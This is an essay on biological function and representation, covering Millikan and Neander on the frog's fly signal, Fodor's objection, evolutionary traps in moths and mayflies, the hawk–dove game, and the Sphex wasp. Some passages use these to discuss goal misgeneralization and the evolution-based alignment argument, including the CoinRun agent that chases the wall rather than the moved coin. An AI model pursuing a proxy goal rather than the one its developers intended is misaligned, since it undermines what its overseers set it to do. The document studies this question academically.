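Karen Neander, who based her account on Ewert's toads, starts from the detector. Scientists explain how a toad picks out certain objects by sight in terms of size, shape and movement, the features that cause its T5(2) cells to fire. Food value doesn't cause them to fire, because it has no effect on the light that reaches the eye. Neander holds that a simple perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of being *caused by*. The toad's signal therefore means something like "small, dark thing moving lengthwise", and the frog's means "small, dark, moving thing". Either signal can be true of an inedible object.

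On Neander's account, even a signal with such a modest meaning can be wrong when the detector is damaged. In Ewert's lesioned toads, an anti-worm makes the cells fire strongly although it lacks the features that are supposed to cause this, so the signal is false. A healthy toad hunting a cardboard worm has a working detector and fake prey, so Neander can say that its signal is true. On Millikan's theory, both toads have a false signal.

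Neander's conclusion depends heavily on the phrase "caused by". If a signal instead represents whatever it has the function of *accompanying*, "food" becomes a possible meaning again, because firing accompanied food in the toad's past.

The object is also only one link in the causal chain. It causes a pattern of light on the retina, which then causes the cells to fire, so the signal might mean that pattern. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent theories based on information still have trouble with error and with picking the right link in this chain. Ewert's recordings offer Neander some help. In freely moving toads, cells in the retina respond to how large an object looks, but cells in the tectum respond to its actual size at different distances. This suggests that the tectal cells are concerned with the object and not just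 its image. (In paralysed toads, both kinds of cell responded to apparent size.)

### Fodor's objection to both

Millikan and Neander both rely on natural selection to give the signal its function. Fodor argues that selection cannot choose between their descriptions:

1. A detector's function depends on what selection favoured it for.
2. In the places where frogs evolved, the small, dark, moving things within reach were the flies, or near enough.
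3. A frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small, dark, moving things would therefore have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring.
4. Selection can only favour one frog over another if they differ in survival or reproduction, so it can't have favoured either of these.
5. The two descriptions disagree about the pellet, so the frog's evolutionary history does not determine whether the frog is wrong about it.

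The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the rival hypothesis that the frog's detector was selected for locating black dots, which gets the frog fed because flies look like black dots.

One reply is that biologists can't treat the two descriptions as interchangeable. Lawrence Shapiro argues in *Darwin and Disjunction* that a state counts as the solution to a selection problem only under particular descriptions. Foraging theory, which predicts what animals should eat, depends on choosing the right description. Its models typically compare the energy in a meal with the time spent getting it, and a black dot as such contains no energy. This answers Fodor's general claim, but it supports Millikan's position more than Neander's.

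Another reply is to consider what would have happened if flies had had only one of the two properties. If they had been nourishing but pale, the frog's cells would not have fired. The cells would still have fired if flies had looked the same but contained no nourishment, though the frog would have gained nothing. The flies' appearance therefore explains why the signal occurred, and their food value explains why it benefited the frog. The mistake in step 4 is to treat these as competing explanations of the same thing.

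But this reply doesn't show that either Millikan or Neander is right. Both can accept that selection favoured a mechanism that responds to small, dark, moving things and *thereby* catches food. They disagree about whether the signal means the small, dark, moving thing or the food. Fodor is wrong that the frog's history doesn't distinguish between the descriptions, but he seems to be right that the history alone doesn't determine which one gives the signal's meaning.

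Fodor later turned the argument against the theory of natural selection in a book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Stevan Harnad notes in his summary of that argument, *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, that biologists need further experiments to find out which of several correlated traits helped an animal survive. Ewert's stripes are a good example of how to separate correlated features, although they show what triggers the cells now, not why those cells spread. *Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on natural selection*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts written before the blogger had read the book, replies that the ambiguity lies in our descriptions. That may answer the objection to natural selection, but it does not tell us what the frog's signal means.

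### Later attempts to fix the meaning

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Marc Artiga lists more than a dozen attempts to answer Fodor, the latest from 2018. He considers the problem still open and offers his own solution.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea begins with what a system reliably achieves and asks which correlation most directly explains its success. For a frog, success is getting food. The signal's correlation with food explains this directly, whereas its correlation with dark, moving things helps to explain it only because such things are usually food. So Shea's test favours "food", like Millikan's, but for a different reason. He also allows different stages of one pathway to have different meanings, so a cell in the retina could represent a small curved edge while a cell in the tectum represents prey.

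Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories relying on history struggle to give a signal a definite meaning while still allowing it to be wrong. He instead looks at where an animal's learning is heading. If a frog learned to ignore pellets because they were not food, this would be evidence that its signal had meant food all along, but a frog that never corrected itself would provide no such evidence.

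Content pragmatism is the view that the frog's signal means whatever is most useful for the explanation at hand, so it means "small, dark, moving" in a study of the eye and "food" in a study of diet. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander argues that this view, when challenged, tends to turn into one of the views it was supposed to replace, such as the view that states like this have no real content.

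The problem also arises for artificial systems. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that most interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside AI models, doesn't deal with the possibility that an internal state misrepresents.

### Wrong about the pellet or wrong to pursue it

On Millikan's reading, the frog misperceives the pellet. Its signal represents food where there is none, and snapping would be the right response if food were there. On Neander's reading, the signal correctly represents a small, dark, moving thing, which suggests that the frog is pursuing a proxy for food. But her theory is about perception and doesn't determine the frog's goal. A frog could see the pellet correctly as a small, dark, moving thing, want food, and wrongly assume that the pellet is food.

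The toad's anatomy counts against such an assumption. Prey-selective cells in the part of the tectum that triggers snapping send their fibres towards the nerve cells that control the jaw and tongue. Hunger and learning can adjust this pathway, but Ewert describes no later stage at which the toad classifies the object again, this time as food. So if Neander is right about the signal, the simplest account is that the snap is a response to small, dark, moving things.

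Millikan has also suggested that some simple signals are both descriptions and instructions. The frog's signal could mean both "food here" and "snap here". If a pellet triggered it, the description would be false and the instruction useless. The error could not be attributed to the frog's belief rather than its goal, because the two would not be separate.

Shah and colleagues' test can be applied without deciding what the signal means, and toads show some capacity for the small adjustment it requires. A toad that repeatedly sees the same worm-like dummy eventually stops responding, but a dummy of the same size with different markings can bring back the full response. Toads can therefore distinguish some objects that they would at first hunt equally. If frogs can likewise distinguish a fly from a pellet, their failure is one of goal, even if Millikan is right that the signal is false.

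Part of the disagreement about goal and capability is therefore about what the animal's signal represents, and more tests of what frogs and toads will snap at would not resolve that part. Even if researchers could predict every snap, Millikan could treat the results as a record of how well the animal detects food and which objects fool it, while Neander could treat them as a more exact description of what the signal represents.

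## Whether natural selection has an intended objective

Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's signal means, but both start from what natural selection favoured in the frog's ancestors. The two definitions of goal misgeneralization also need a standard, which is the intended objective. CoinRun's designers set one, but nobody set one for the moth, the mayfly or the frog.

If nothing in evolution takes the place of designers who intend an objective, no insect can pursue the *wrong* goal, and a mayfly that lays eggs on asphalt is no more mistaken than a stone that rolls downhill. One could accept that conclusion, or say instead that reproductive success is the standard, that each trait has its own standard, or that organisms have an objective only under certain conditions.

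### The argument from contraception

Much of the recent debate comes from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, where some people argue from human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own offspring and its effect on the reproduction of relatives. Yet people use contraception, and few try to spread their genes as widely as they could. A process that selects for one thing can therefore produce a mind that pursues another, so an AI trained to serve human ends might not pursue them.

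*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) replies that evolution is not a person and has no goals. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell instead accepts that evolution has an objective, roughly the number of copies of human genes, but denies that humans have missed it. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species, and he considers individuals' use of condoms a detail of a very successful design.

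The two replies disagree about whether there is an objective. If there is one, it could belong to the gene, the individual or the species. Both questions also arise in the case of a moth.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

Suppose a breeder likes pale moths, so she lets all of them breed but only half of the dark ones. The pale moths then leave twice as many offspring on average, which makes their fitness twice as high. This difference in fitness measures how strongly she favoured pale moths, but her target was colour, not fitness. If she had liked dark moths, the dark ones would have had the higher fitness.

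Traits spread in the same way when nobody is choosing. After soot blackened the trees in parts of industrial England, birds found pale peppered moths more easily, and dark ones spread. When the air became cleaner, the pale ones returned. One can say that selection favoured darkness and then paleness, and that "fitness" was just the name for whichever was spreading. On that description, no single objective lasted through the change. By the same reasoning, selection favoured insects that kept their backs to the brightest part of the view, and an insect at a lamp still does so, so it has not missed any objective.

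But the breeder's moths leave more offspring because she picked their colour, whereas dark moths spread in the sooty wood because birds overlooked them and they lived to breed. Differences in survival and reproduction explain why dark moths spread in one period and pale moths in another. "Match the bark" would cover both periods too, but it wouldn't explain why moths have wings. Reproduction, unlike any particular trait, is common to all these cases. It could therefore serve as a score, though that doesn't make it anyone's goal.

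### Fitness as a training score

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks, has no goals either. It repeatedly adjusts a program's numbers in whichever direction reduces a measure of error called the loss. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* itself finds no fundamental problem with restating the argument from evolution with a loss function in place of a goal.

The post also objects to the comparison with AI training. Natural selection acts on genomes, and a genome can hardly specify an adult brain that wants something as abstract as spreading its own genes. AI training acts directly on the program people will use. The post concludes that evolution shows only that a creature's goals *can* differ from the criterion it was selected by.

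The point about genomes matters even more for insects, because a mayfly's genome can build an eye that detects polarized light but presumably not a concept of descendants. Neither of the 2022 definitions requires an animal to represent the intended objective. Its behaviour only has to serve that objective. If goal misgeneralization meant failing to want descendants, every mayfly would show it, including those that lay their eggs in the right stream.

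*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between Cannell and a critic who writes as TekhneMakre, shows that much of the argument does not require evolution to have an intention. The critic stops saying that evolution has a utility function, meaning a ranking of long-run futures, and compares it to a program that searches for fast chip layouts. The program reliably finds them but has no preferences about the rest of the world.

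The critic still accepts a weaker idea called "selection-misalignment", in which a powerful process selects for one thing and produces a strategic agent that pursues another. A moth would not qualify because it is not a strategic agent, but the definitions from machine learning can include a reflex.

A score must also apply to new situations, not just record past successes. Suppose CoinRun's designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end wall, where the coin always was in training. The agent would have received the same points at almost the same moments, and training would have produced almost the same agent. But that agent would have been right to run past a coin that someone had moved. The actual agent was wrong to do so because the rule rewarded it for reaching the coin, and that rule still applied after the coin had moved.

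Nature has no written rule, which is why Fodor could say that the frog's history fits two descriptions equally well. Biologists can still measure reproduction in a new environment without anyone deciding how to extend a rule. For example, they can count the offspring from a mayfly's eggs whether she lays them on a road or in a stream.

It is less clear whose reproduction to count. In the comments on Cannell's post, TekhneMakre imagines a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. The gene spreads until every member carries it, even if the species then dies out. A gene with the reverse effects disappears. TekhneMakre concludes that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population rather than their total number of copies.

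Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, where it works against such genes, and that humans score well on any reasonable count. TekhneMakre thinks selection within species is far stronger. If so, selection could make a whole population worse off.

### Hawks and doves

The hawk–dove game is a standard model of animals of one species competing for a resource, such as food, worth 2 units of fitness. "Doves" display but retreat if attacked. "Hawks" fight until one of them is injured, which reduces the loser's fitness by 4 units.

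When two doves meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize, so each averages 1. A hawk that meets a dove takes the prize, leaving the dove with 0. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, which averages −1.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's average payoff | −1 | 2 |
| Dove's average payoff | 0 | 1 |

These payoffs add to a baseline number of offspring, so a payoff of −1 means one unit below the baseline. Assume the animals meet at random and offspring behave like their parents.

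In a population of doves, everyone averages 1. A single hawk would get 2 from every contest, so hawks spread. As they become common, they meet each other more often and do less well. If *p* is the proportion of hawks, the average payoffs are:

- Hawks: −*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p*
- Doves: 1 − *p*

These both equal 0.5 when *p* is one half. Hawks do better below that proportion and doves do better above it, so the population settles at one half.

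The average payoff for the whole population is *p*(2 − 3*p*) + (1 − *p*)², which simplifies to 1 − 2*p*². It starts at 1 when every animal is a dove, and selection alone halves it to 0.5 by increasing the proportion of hawks.

This seems to contradict Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which many readers have taken to mean that selection can't lower a population's average fitness. But on George Price's 1972 interpretation, the theorem describes only part of the change in average fitness. Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that this part is the change that would occur if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same.

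For example, suppose hawks increase from 10% to 20% of the population. At 10%, hawks get an average payoff of 1.7 and doves 0.9, so the overall average is 0.98. If those payoffs stayed the same, the new average would be 1.06. But the additional hawks reduce the payoffs to 1.4 and 0.8, so the real average is 0.92. The theorem is about the hypothetical rise of 0.08, while the actual average falls by 0.06. Birch argues that the rise can't be treated as the whole effect of selection, because selection also produced the extra hawks that lowered the payoffs.

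Individuals in the final population are nevertheless doing as well as they can. Given what the others do, a hawk would gain nothing by becoming a dove, or a dove by becoming a hawk. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Paternotte (2020) therefore separates whether selection maximizes something from whether it produces individuals that act as if they were maximizing something.

Birch makes a further distinction between where a population settles and which way it is moving. This gives four claims, all of which have counterexamples:

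| Claim | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Populations settle only where average fitness is highest | Hawks and doves settle at 0.5, although 1 is possible |
| Selection moves populations towards higher average fitness | The average falls from 1 to 0.5 as hawks spread |
| Populations settle only where every individual has the best available trait | Sickle-cell anaemia persists where there is malaria |
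| Selection moves populations towards such a point | Three types that each beat one rival and lose to the other can replace each other in an endless cycle |

The sickle-cell case results from how inheritance works. One copy of the gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause anaemia. Even if everyone had one copy, the best available combination, the population couldn't stay that way, because about a quarter of the children would have two copies and another quarter would have none.

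In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar makes a stronger claim about games like hawk–dove, in which a trait's success depends on how common it is. He considers it implausible that selection in such games maximizes any quantity closely related to fitness.

Even so, a mayfly that lays her eggs on asphalt would have left more offspring by laying them in the creek, because eggs on asphalt die whatever other mayflies do. Robertson and Hutto's third criterion for a trap depends on this kind of comparison, not on the population's average. Other animals' choices can still affect the comparison. If every bird left a sprayed wood for a healthy one, the healthy wood might become too crowded for the move to help.

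### When organisms can count as maximizers

Biologists who study behaviour often assume that animals act as if they were trying to maximize their fitness. The philosopher Samir Okasha gives the example of a female rat that kills her malformed offspring. Biologists may explain this by saying that she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether such statements are literally true, reflect a human bias, or are a useful way of thinking. Gardner (2019) defends them as a scientific tool, because people solve many problems more easily when they think about agents with goals.

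Alan Grafen has tried to give this way of thinking a mathematical basis. *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen 2002) connects models of changing gene frequencies to optimization programmes, which specify a set of options and a quantity to be maximized. One result is that if every individual is already doing the best it can, selection does not change gene frequencies and would not favour any available alternative that appeared.

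The proofs depend on strict conditions, which Birch sets out. They assume that there are no mutations, that inheritance doesn't favour one gene copy over another, and that all individuals face the same problem. The 2002 version also excludes social interactions and cases where a trait's success depends on how common it is. Grafen later allowed for social interactions by using inclusive fitness as the quantity to be maximized, but he kept the second exclusion.

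The hawk–dove game violates it. Other theorists have suggested treating the current mix of behaviours as part of each animal's environment, which makes hawks and doves both optimal when each makes up half the population. The best behaviour may then change from one generation to the next, which Birch thinks may be unavoidable.

Grafen argues in *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory* that people who say selection maximizes nothing have misunderstood what fitness maximization means. Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, are broadly sympathetic to his aims.

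Birch accepts the proofs but denies they show that populations settle where every individual does the best it can. In the sickle-cell case, a population made up entirely of carriers fits Grafen's description of a point where selection has nothing to work on, yet it changes in the next generation. Birch suggests looking for the conditions under which selection would bring a particular trait close to its best form, then checking whether they held in the trait's past.

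Two of those conditions are directly relevant to traps. The trait must have evolved in much the same environment for long enough, and its genetic basis must have been flexible enough to change. An evolutionary trap begins with a rapid change in the environment. A biologist can therefore treat the dorsal light response as a good way to stay upright under an open sky, but has no reason to expect it to work well beside a lamp.

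Okasha adds a condition about the organism itself in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that treating something as an agent requires "unity of purpose", which organisms usually have because their traits work towards the same end, enhancing fitness. Genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome would weaken that unity.

Peter Godfrey-Smith criticizes the habit of treating organisms as agents, calling it "Darwinian paranoia". *Agential thinking* recounts Daniel Dennett's complaint that Godfrey-Smith supports this charge with neither illuminating examples nor an extended argument, and then tries to supply the missing account of the habit's dangers.

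A moth at a lamp seems to have a unified purpose, since its eyes, wings and balance reflex all evolved to help it survive and breed, and the lamp that causes the trouble is external. One may therefore treat the moth as an agent whose overall goal is fitness. But this doesn't help to classify its failure, because every moth would have that goal, whether it was chasing lamps or had lost its sense of "up". Fitness can serve as the intended objective here, but not also as the behavioural objective, which is the goal that the moth's behaviour at the lamp appears to pursue.

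### A standard for each trait

A trait's selected-effect function is the effect for which its ancestors were selected. Millikan and Neander use this idea to decide what the frog's signal means, but it applies to any evolved trait, including those that don't represent anything. It provides a standard for what an insect's reflex is supposed to do, without implying that evolution, or even the insect, has an overall objective.

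Functions differ from goals. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and the two need not be the same. He takes an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day as the light changes. Wright said in 1973 that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them fairly constant, which experiments with artificial lights can confirm, while its function is to maintain their supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be something else that varies with light, such as avoiding predators, but he agrees that it can differ from the goal.

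The plankton's behaviour has the same structure as an evolutionary trap. Light is the cue, and if Okasha is right, it used to indicate safety from predators. If someone shone a lamp into the lake at night, the plankton might move to a depth with the usual amount of light and be unsafe there. Their function would then serve as the intended objective, and their goal as the behavioural objective.

The function of the insect's balance reflex is harder to single out, because its effects form a chain. Turning its back to the brightest region normally keeps the insect upright, which keeps it in the air, which helps it survive. Okasha says that choosing one effect in such a chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. The choice matters at a lamp, because there the insect turns its back to the light but doesn't stay upright.

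Staying upright is more plausibly the function than keeping the back to the light, because staying upright would have benefited the insect's ancestors by itself. An insect with light on its back would have gained nothing if it was upside down, but one that stayed upright in some other way would have flown just as well.

By this standard, the reflex fails at the lamp even though nothing in the insect is broken, because the reflex does not keep the insect upright when the brightest thing in view is below it.

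### Three verdicts on a trapped moth

The standards can be compared by applying them to four invented moths. The first circles a lamp until it dies without mating. The second has already laid all her eggs when she reaches the lamp. The third circles for an hour, happens to meet a mate there, and leaves as many offspring as it would have elsewhere. The fourth flies past the lamp upright, and a bat eats it before it can mate.

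| Moth | Has the response that past selection favoured? | Loses offspring? | Does the reflex keep it upright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies before mating | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has already laid her eggs | Yes | No | No |
| Meets a mate at the lamp | Yes | No | No |
| Eaten by a bat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If natural selection has no objective and supplies only a list of favoured responses, none of these moths has failed, because they all have the response that spread among their ancestors. On this view, goal misgeneralization is impossible in animals, since a mechanism that responds as it always has can't be wrong.

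Judged by present fitness, the first moth went wrong, but so did the one that met the bat, while the two that circled without losing any offspring did not. Ecologists can avoid much of this difficulty by averaging over many individuals and comparing the options available to them, which reduces the effect of luck. They can then learn whether coming near lamps reduces the number of offspring moths have, but not whether a particular reflex performed its function on a particular night.

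The success of the species is an even coarser measure. Cannell notes that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, so he doesn't treat an individual's failure to reproduce as evidence of misalignment. By that standard, the deaths of millions of moths at lamps wouldn't count as a failure as long as the species remained abundant. The standard may suit an argument about humanity's success, but it doesn't explain what went wrong with one moth.

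The function of the reflex distinguishes the three moths that circled from the one that flew past. It also comes closest to what the machine learning definitions require, because it was fixed before the lamp appeared and applies to the behaviour in question. A mayfly that lays her eggs on asphalt fails by the standards of both function and present fitness. Her response to polarized light spread because it got eggs into water, and eggs laid on a road do not survive.

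Knowing the function still doesn't settle whether the failure is one of goal or of capability. The function is what the insect should have achieved, and the insect failed to achieve it under either description.

### Selection that continues in the trap

The CoinRun agents had stopped learning before researchers moved the coin. Animals caught by false cues are still subject to selection, so the conditions that reveal their failure can also change their descendants. The city moths that fly to light less than their country relatives may be an example.

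How fast this happens depends on how much the trap reduces the number of offspring. Suppose 1% of a moth population has an inherited tendency to ignore lamps, and the other 99% leave 10% fewer offspring because of the lamps. If offspring inherit their parent's type and ignoring lamps has no disadvantages, the ratio of lamp-ignorers to the rest grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each generation. Lamp-ignorers make up half the population after about 44 generations. If lamps reduce the others' offspring by only 1%, it takes about 457 generations.

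Here fitness measures how strong selection is, but this also supports using it as a score. Differences in reproduction explain why the original reflex spread under open skies and why a modified one would spread under street lamps. If we treat reproduction as the score, we can say that the score stayed the same while the best response to the environment changed, whereas if selection's target was "keep your back to the light", we have to say that the target later changed.

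Continued selection doesn't guarantee that a population will stop responding to a false cue. Selection needs inherited differences, and if every female mayfly lays as readily on asphalt as on water, no family will leave more offspring by avoiding asphalt. A population may also die out before a rare variant that avoids the false cue becomes common, because selection within a population doesn't prevent the population from shrinking.

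A trait's function depends on the history of selection behind it, so when animals do adapt, the standard for judging them also changes. After moths had lived in a city for enough generations, street lamps would be among the conditions that had shaped their balance reflex. The dark countryside would then be a trap for any moth that relied so little on light that it lost its balance there.

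## The digger wasp, the goose and the attribution of goals to reflexes

A moth's balance reflex fails to serve its function near a lamp, but that doesn't show that the reflex has a goal. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether an animal controlled by reflexes pursues any goal. Since the 1960s, those who argue that it doesn't have often cited a story about a digger wasp.

### The wasp and the moved cricket

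A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and brings it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she fetches it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the usual version of the story, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp never took it straight in.

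Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who had co-founded an aerospace company, told the story in a 1963 book about the brain and compared the wasp's routine to a subroutine in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter quoted him in a magazine column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Daniel Dennett had been quoting the same passage since 1973. In *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will, he used it to express the fear that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

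In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the passage to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported the forty trials in 1879 and found the same stubbornness in every wasp he tested in that colony. A few lines later, however, Fabre described a second colony of the same species. After two or three trials, a wasp there took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and sooner or later her neighbours did the same. In a third place, the trick worked every time. Fabre decided that the quick learners were exceptions, but did not say why. The stubborn wasps fitted his belief that God had created each species with its instincts.

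The contrary evidence then dropped out of the story in two steps. Wooldridge's likely source, a popular biology book of 1931, left out Fabre's second colony but did mention that two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, had tested a wasp that eventually took her prey straight in. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams as well, along with Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. Keijzer collected the main tests:

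| Tested by | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex*, first colony | No wasp changed her routine, one of them in 40 trials |
| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, second colony | Wasps took the cricket straight in after a few trials |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One great golden digger, tested on three days | She took her prey straight in after four to seven repetitions |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions before a wasp changed her routine |
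| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repetitions at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 great golden diggers | 12 repeated the check in all 15 trials, 10 stopped repeating it sooner, 9 did not finish |

The repetition is therefore common but far from universal. It may be useful. Walter Teschner found that some wasps turn round inside the burrow to come out head first and grip the prey, and a wasp that skipped the visit would need another way to turn. Jane Brockmann thought the repeated visits almost certainly help with prey that jams in the tunnel when it goes in backwards.

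One of Teschner's wasps had dug her nest on a steep sandy slope. Six times she brought a caterpillar to the entrance and failed to seize it in time as she turned round. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, dragged it above the hole, and held it back with her legs while she turned.

Variation alone doesn't show that a wasp has goals, because a mechanical routine that weakened slightly with each use would also end after a few trials. But the wasp that repeated her visit forty times is poor evidence *against* goals. Each time she came out, the cricket was not where she had left it, and she looked around, found it and brought it back to the same spot. Brockmann moved the prey to 15 positions, up to eight centimetres away on every side of the entrance, and only five of her 31 wasps gave up looking. A fixed chain of movements could not have retrieved the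 prey from so many positions. Some wasps never changed the order of the steps, but they adjusted the retrieval to wherever the cricket was.

### The goose without an egg

In a 1938 study of greylag geese, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen distinguished a flexible part of an act from a rigid part. When a goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches her neck over it and rolls it home with the underside of her bill. An egg does not roll straight, so she moves her bill from side to side to stop it from slipping away. If someone takes the egg away after she has begun to pull, the sideways movements stop, but she goes on drawing her head back towards the nest.

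Lorenz and Tinbergen called the pull an instinctive pattern and the corrections a taxis, meaning a movement steered by a stimulus. Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1958) explains that Lorenz called instinctive movements "fixed patterns" because all members of a species perform them in the same way, which suggested that animals inherit the timing of the muscle actions.

While the egg is there, "get the egg back into the nest" describes the whole act well. Once it has gone, a goose with that goal should stop and look for it. She doesn't, so the goal predicts the wrong thing for the pull. It does better for the corrections, which depend on where the egg is from moment to moment and end when there is nothing to correct. (The goose can also make a different kind of mistake. Müller, in *The Foundations of Cognition*, remarks on the surprising variety of objects that geese will treat as eggs.)

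People call both kinds of movement "reflexes", but the moth's dorsal light response is like the goose's corrections. It keeps adjusting the insect's lean to the lamp's direction, rather than running to completion once the lamp has set it off. The goose's empty pull is therefore a reason to deny goals to some reflexes, but not to the moth's.

### Loeb's tropisms and Jennings's trials

Biologists had argued about reflexes and goals a generation before Lorenz. Jacques Loeb, a German physiologist who moved to the United States, held that animals turn towards light much as plants bend towards it. If light comes from the left, it stimulates the left eye more than the right. This changes the tension in the muscles on one side of the body, and the animal turns until both eyes receive the same amount of light. It then moves straight ahead, which takes it to the light. Loeb called this a tropism, or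 forced movement. One of his examples was a moth flying into a flame, and he denied that it did so out of curiosity or a liking for light.

Loeb was probably wrong about the moth's path, since the insects that Fabian and colleagues filmed mostly flew across the line to the lamp rather than along it. But his kind of explanation has lasted. Turtle hatchlings have been proposed to turn until both eyes receive equal light, which would be a tropism in exactly his sense, and the dorsal light response is a similar mechanism that tilts the body.

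The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings replied that even single-celled organisms are more flexible than this. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), he described what *Paramecium* does when it swims into an irritating chemical. It backs up, turns towards a fixed side of its body regardless of where the chemical is, and swims forward again, repeating this until it no longer meets the chemical. A tropism would require it to turn directly away.

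Jennings also let grains of red pigment drift onto *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives attached to a surface. At first it bent to one side. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of the hairs around its mouth, which pushed the water away. Next it contracted into its tube, and eventually it broke loose and swam off. Its response changed even though the stimulus stayed the same. When Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena repeated the experiment in 2019, they saw the same kinds of response, although the order varied between cells.

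Loeb's animal has one way of responding, so anyone who knows the mechanism can predict what it will do. Jennings's *Stentor* has several, which are most easily described together as responses that may get it away from the grains. Jennings thought that if an amoeba were as large as a dog, people would attribute hunger and desire to it, as they do to a dog, because this would help them predict its actions. His point was that the description is useful, and he did not claim that the amoeba felt anything. Dennett later built a general theory on the same consideration.

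### Three ways to predict a system

Suppose you want to know what something will do next. According to Dennett, you can adopt one of three stances towards it:

- From the physical stance, you use what it is made of and the laws of nature. This always works in principle, but it often takes far too much calculation. It is also how you would have to predict an alarm clock that someone had pumped full of liquid helium.
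- From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips.
- From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. You then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

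Dennett (1971) introduced the stances in *Intentional Systems* using the example of a chess computer. The best programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict by following the instructions. An opponent did better to work out the best move and assume that the computer would make it. Dennett added that this prediction did not depend on whether the computer "really" had beliefs.

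Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that anything is a believer in the full sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, because there is nothing more to being one. The stance works on people and most mammals. It also works, to some degree, on a clam that keeps its shell shut until it is "convinced" that the danger has passed, and on a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough.

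Dennett admits that a thermostat is about the poorest example of a believer one could find. It could have half a dozen beliefs at most, and even crediting it with those overstates what is in it, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its states concern this room only because of how it is wired. With different attachments, the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it an eye that could recognise shivering people, an ear, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, it would be harder to use for anything except heating a room, and its states would be more definitely about temperature.

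A thermostat illustrates the difficulty of interpreting how animals respond to false cues. If someone holds a candle under an ordinary thermostat in a cold room, it turns the boiler off. We could say that it wants the room to be warm and falsely believes that it is, or that it wants its sensor to be warm and has succeeded. With one sensor and one switch, nothing about the device favours either description. Suppose an improved thermostat could also detect people shivering, and turned the boiler back on when they did. The first description would then fit better, because the device would be treating the warmth of its sensor as potentially misleading evidence about the room.

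### Does every behaviour fit some goal?

One objection to this way of attributing goals is that it attributes them to too many things. According to Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett himself considers the lectern he is speaking from. If we suppose that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will keep still.

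His answer is that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds nothing, because everyone already knew it would not move and invented a wish to match. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) turns this answer into a test. A pattern in some data is real if the data can be described in less space than an item-by-item list would take.

His illustration is a grid of 900 black or white dots. Listing them all takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars, a short rule covers most of them, and you need only add the exceptions. When 1% of the dots break the rule, the shortest way to record which ones takes about 70 bits. When a quarter break it, this takes about 730 bits, so using the rule is still shorter than listing every dot. When half break it, the rule no longer shortens the description, and the bars have disappeared. By the same test, "it stays put" already describes everything the lectern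 does, and mentioning its wishes only makes the description longer.

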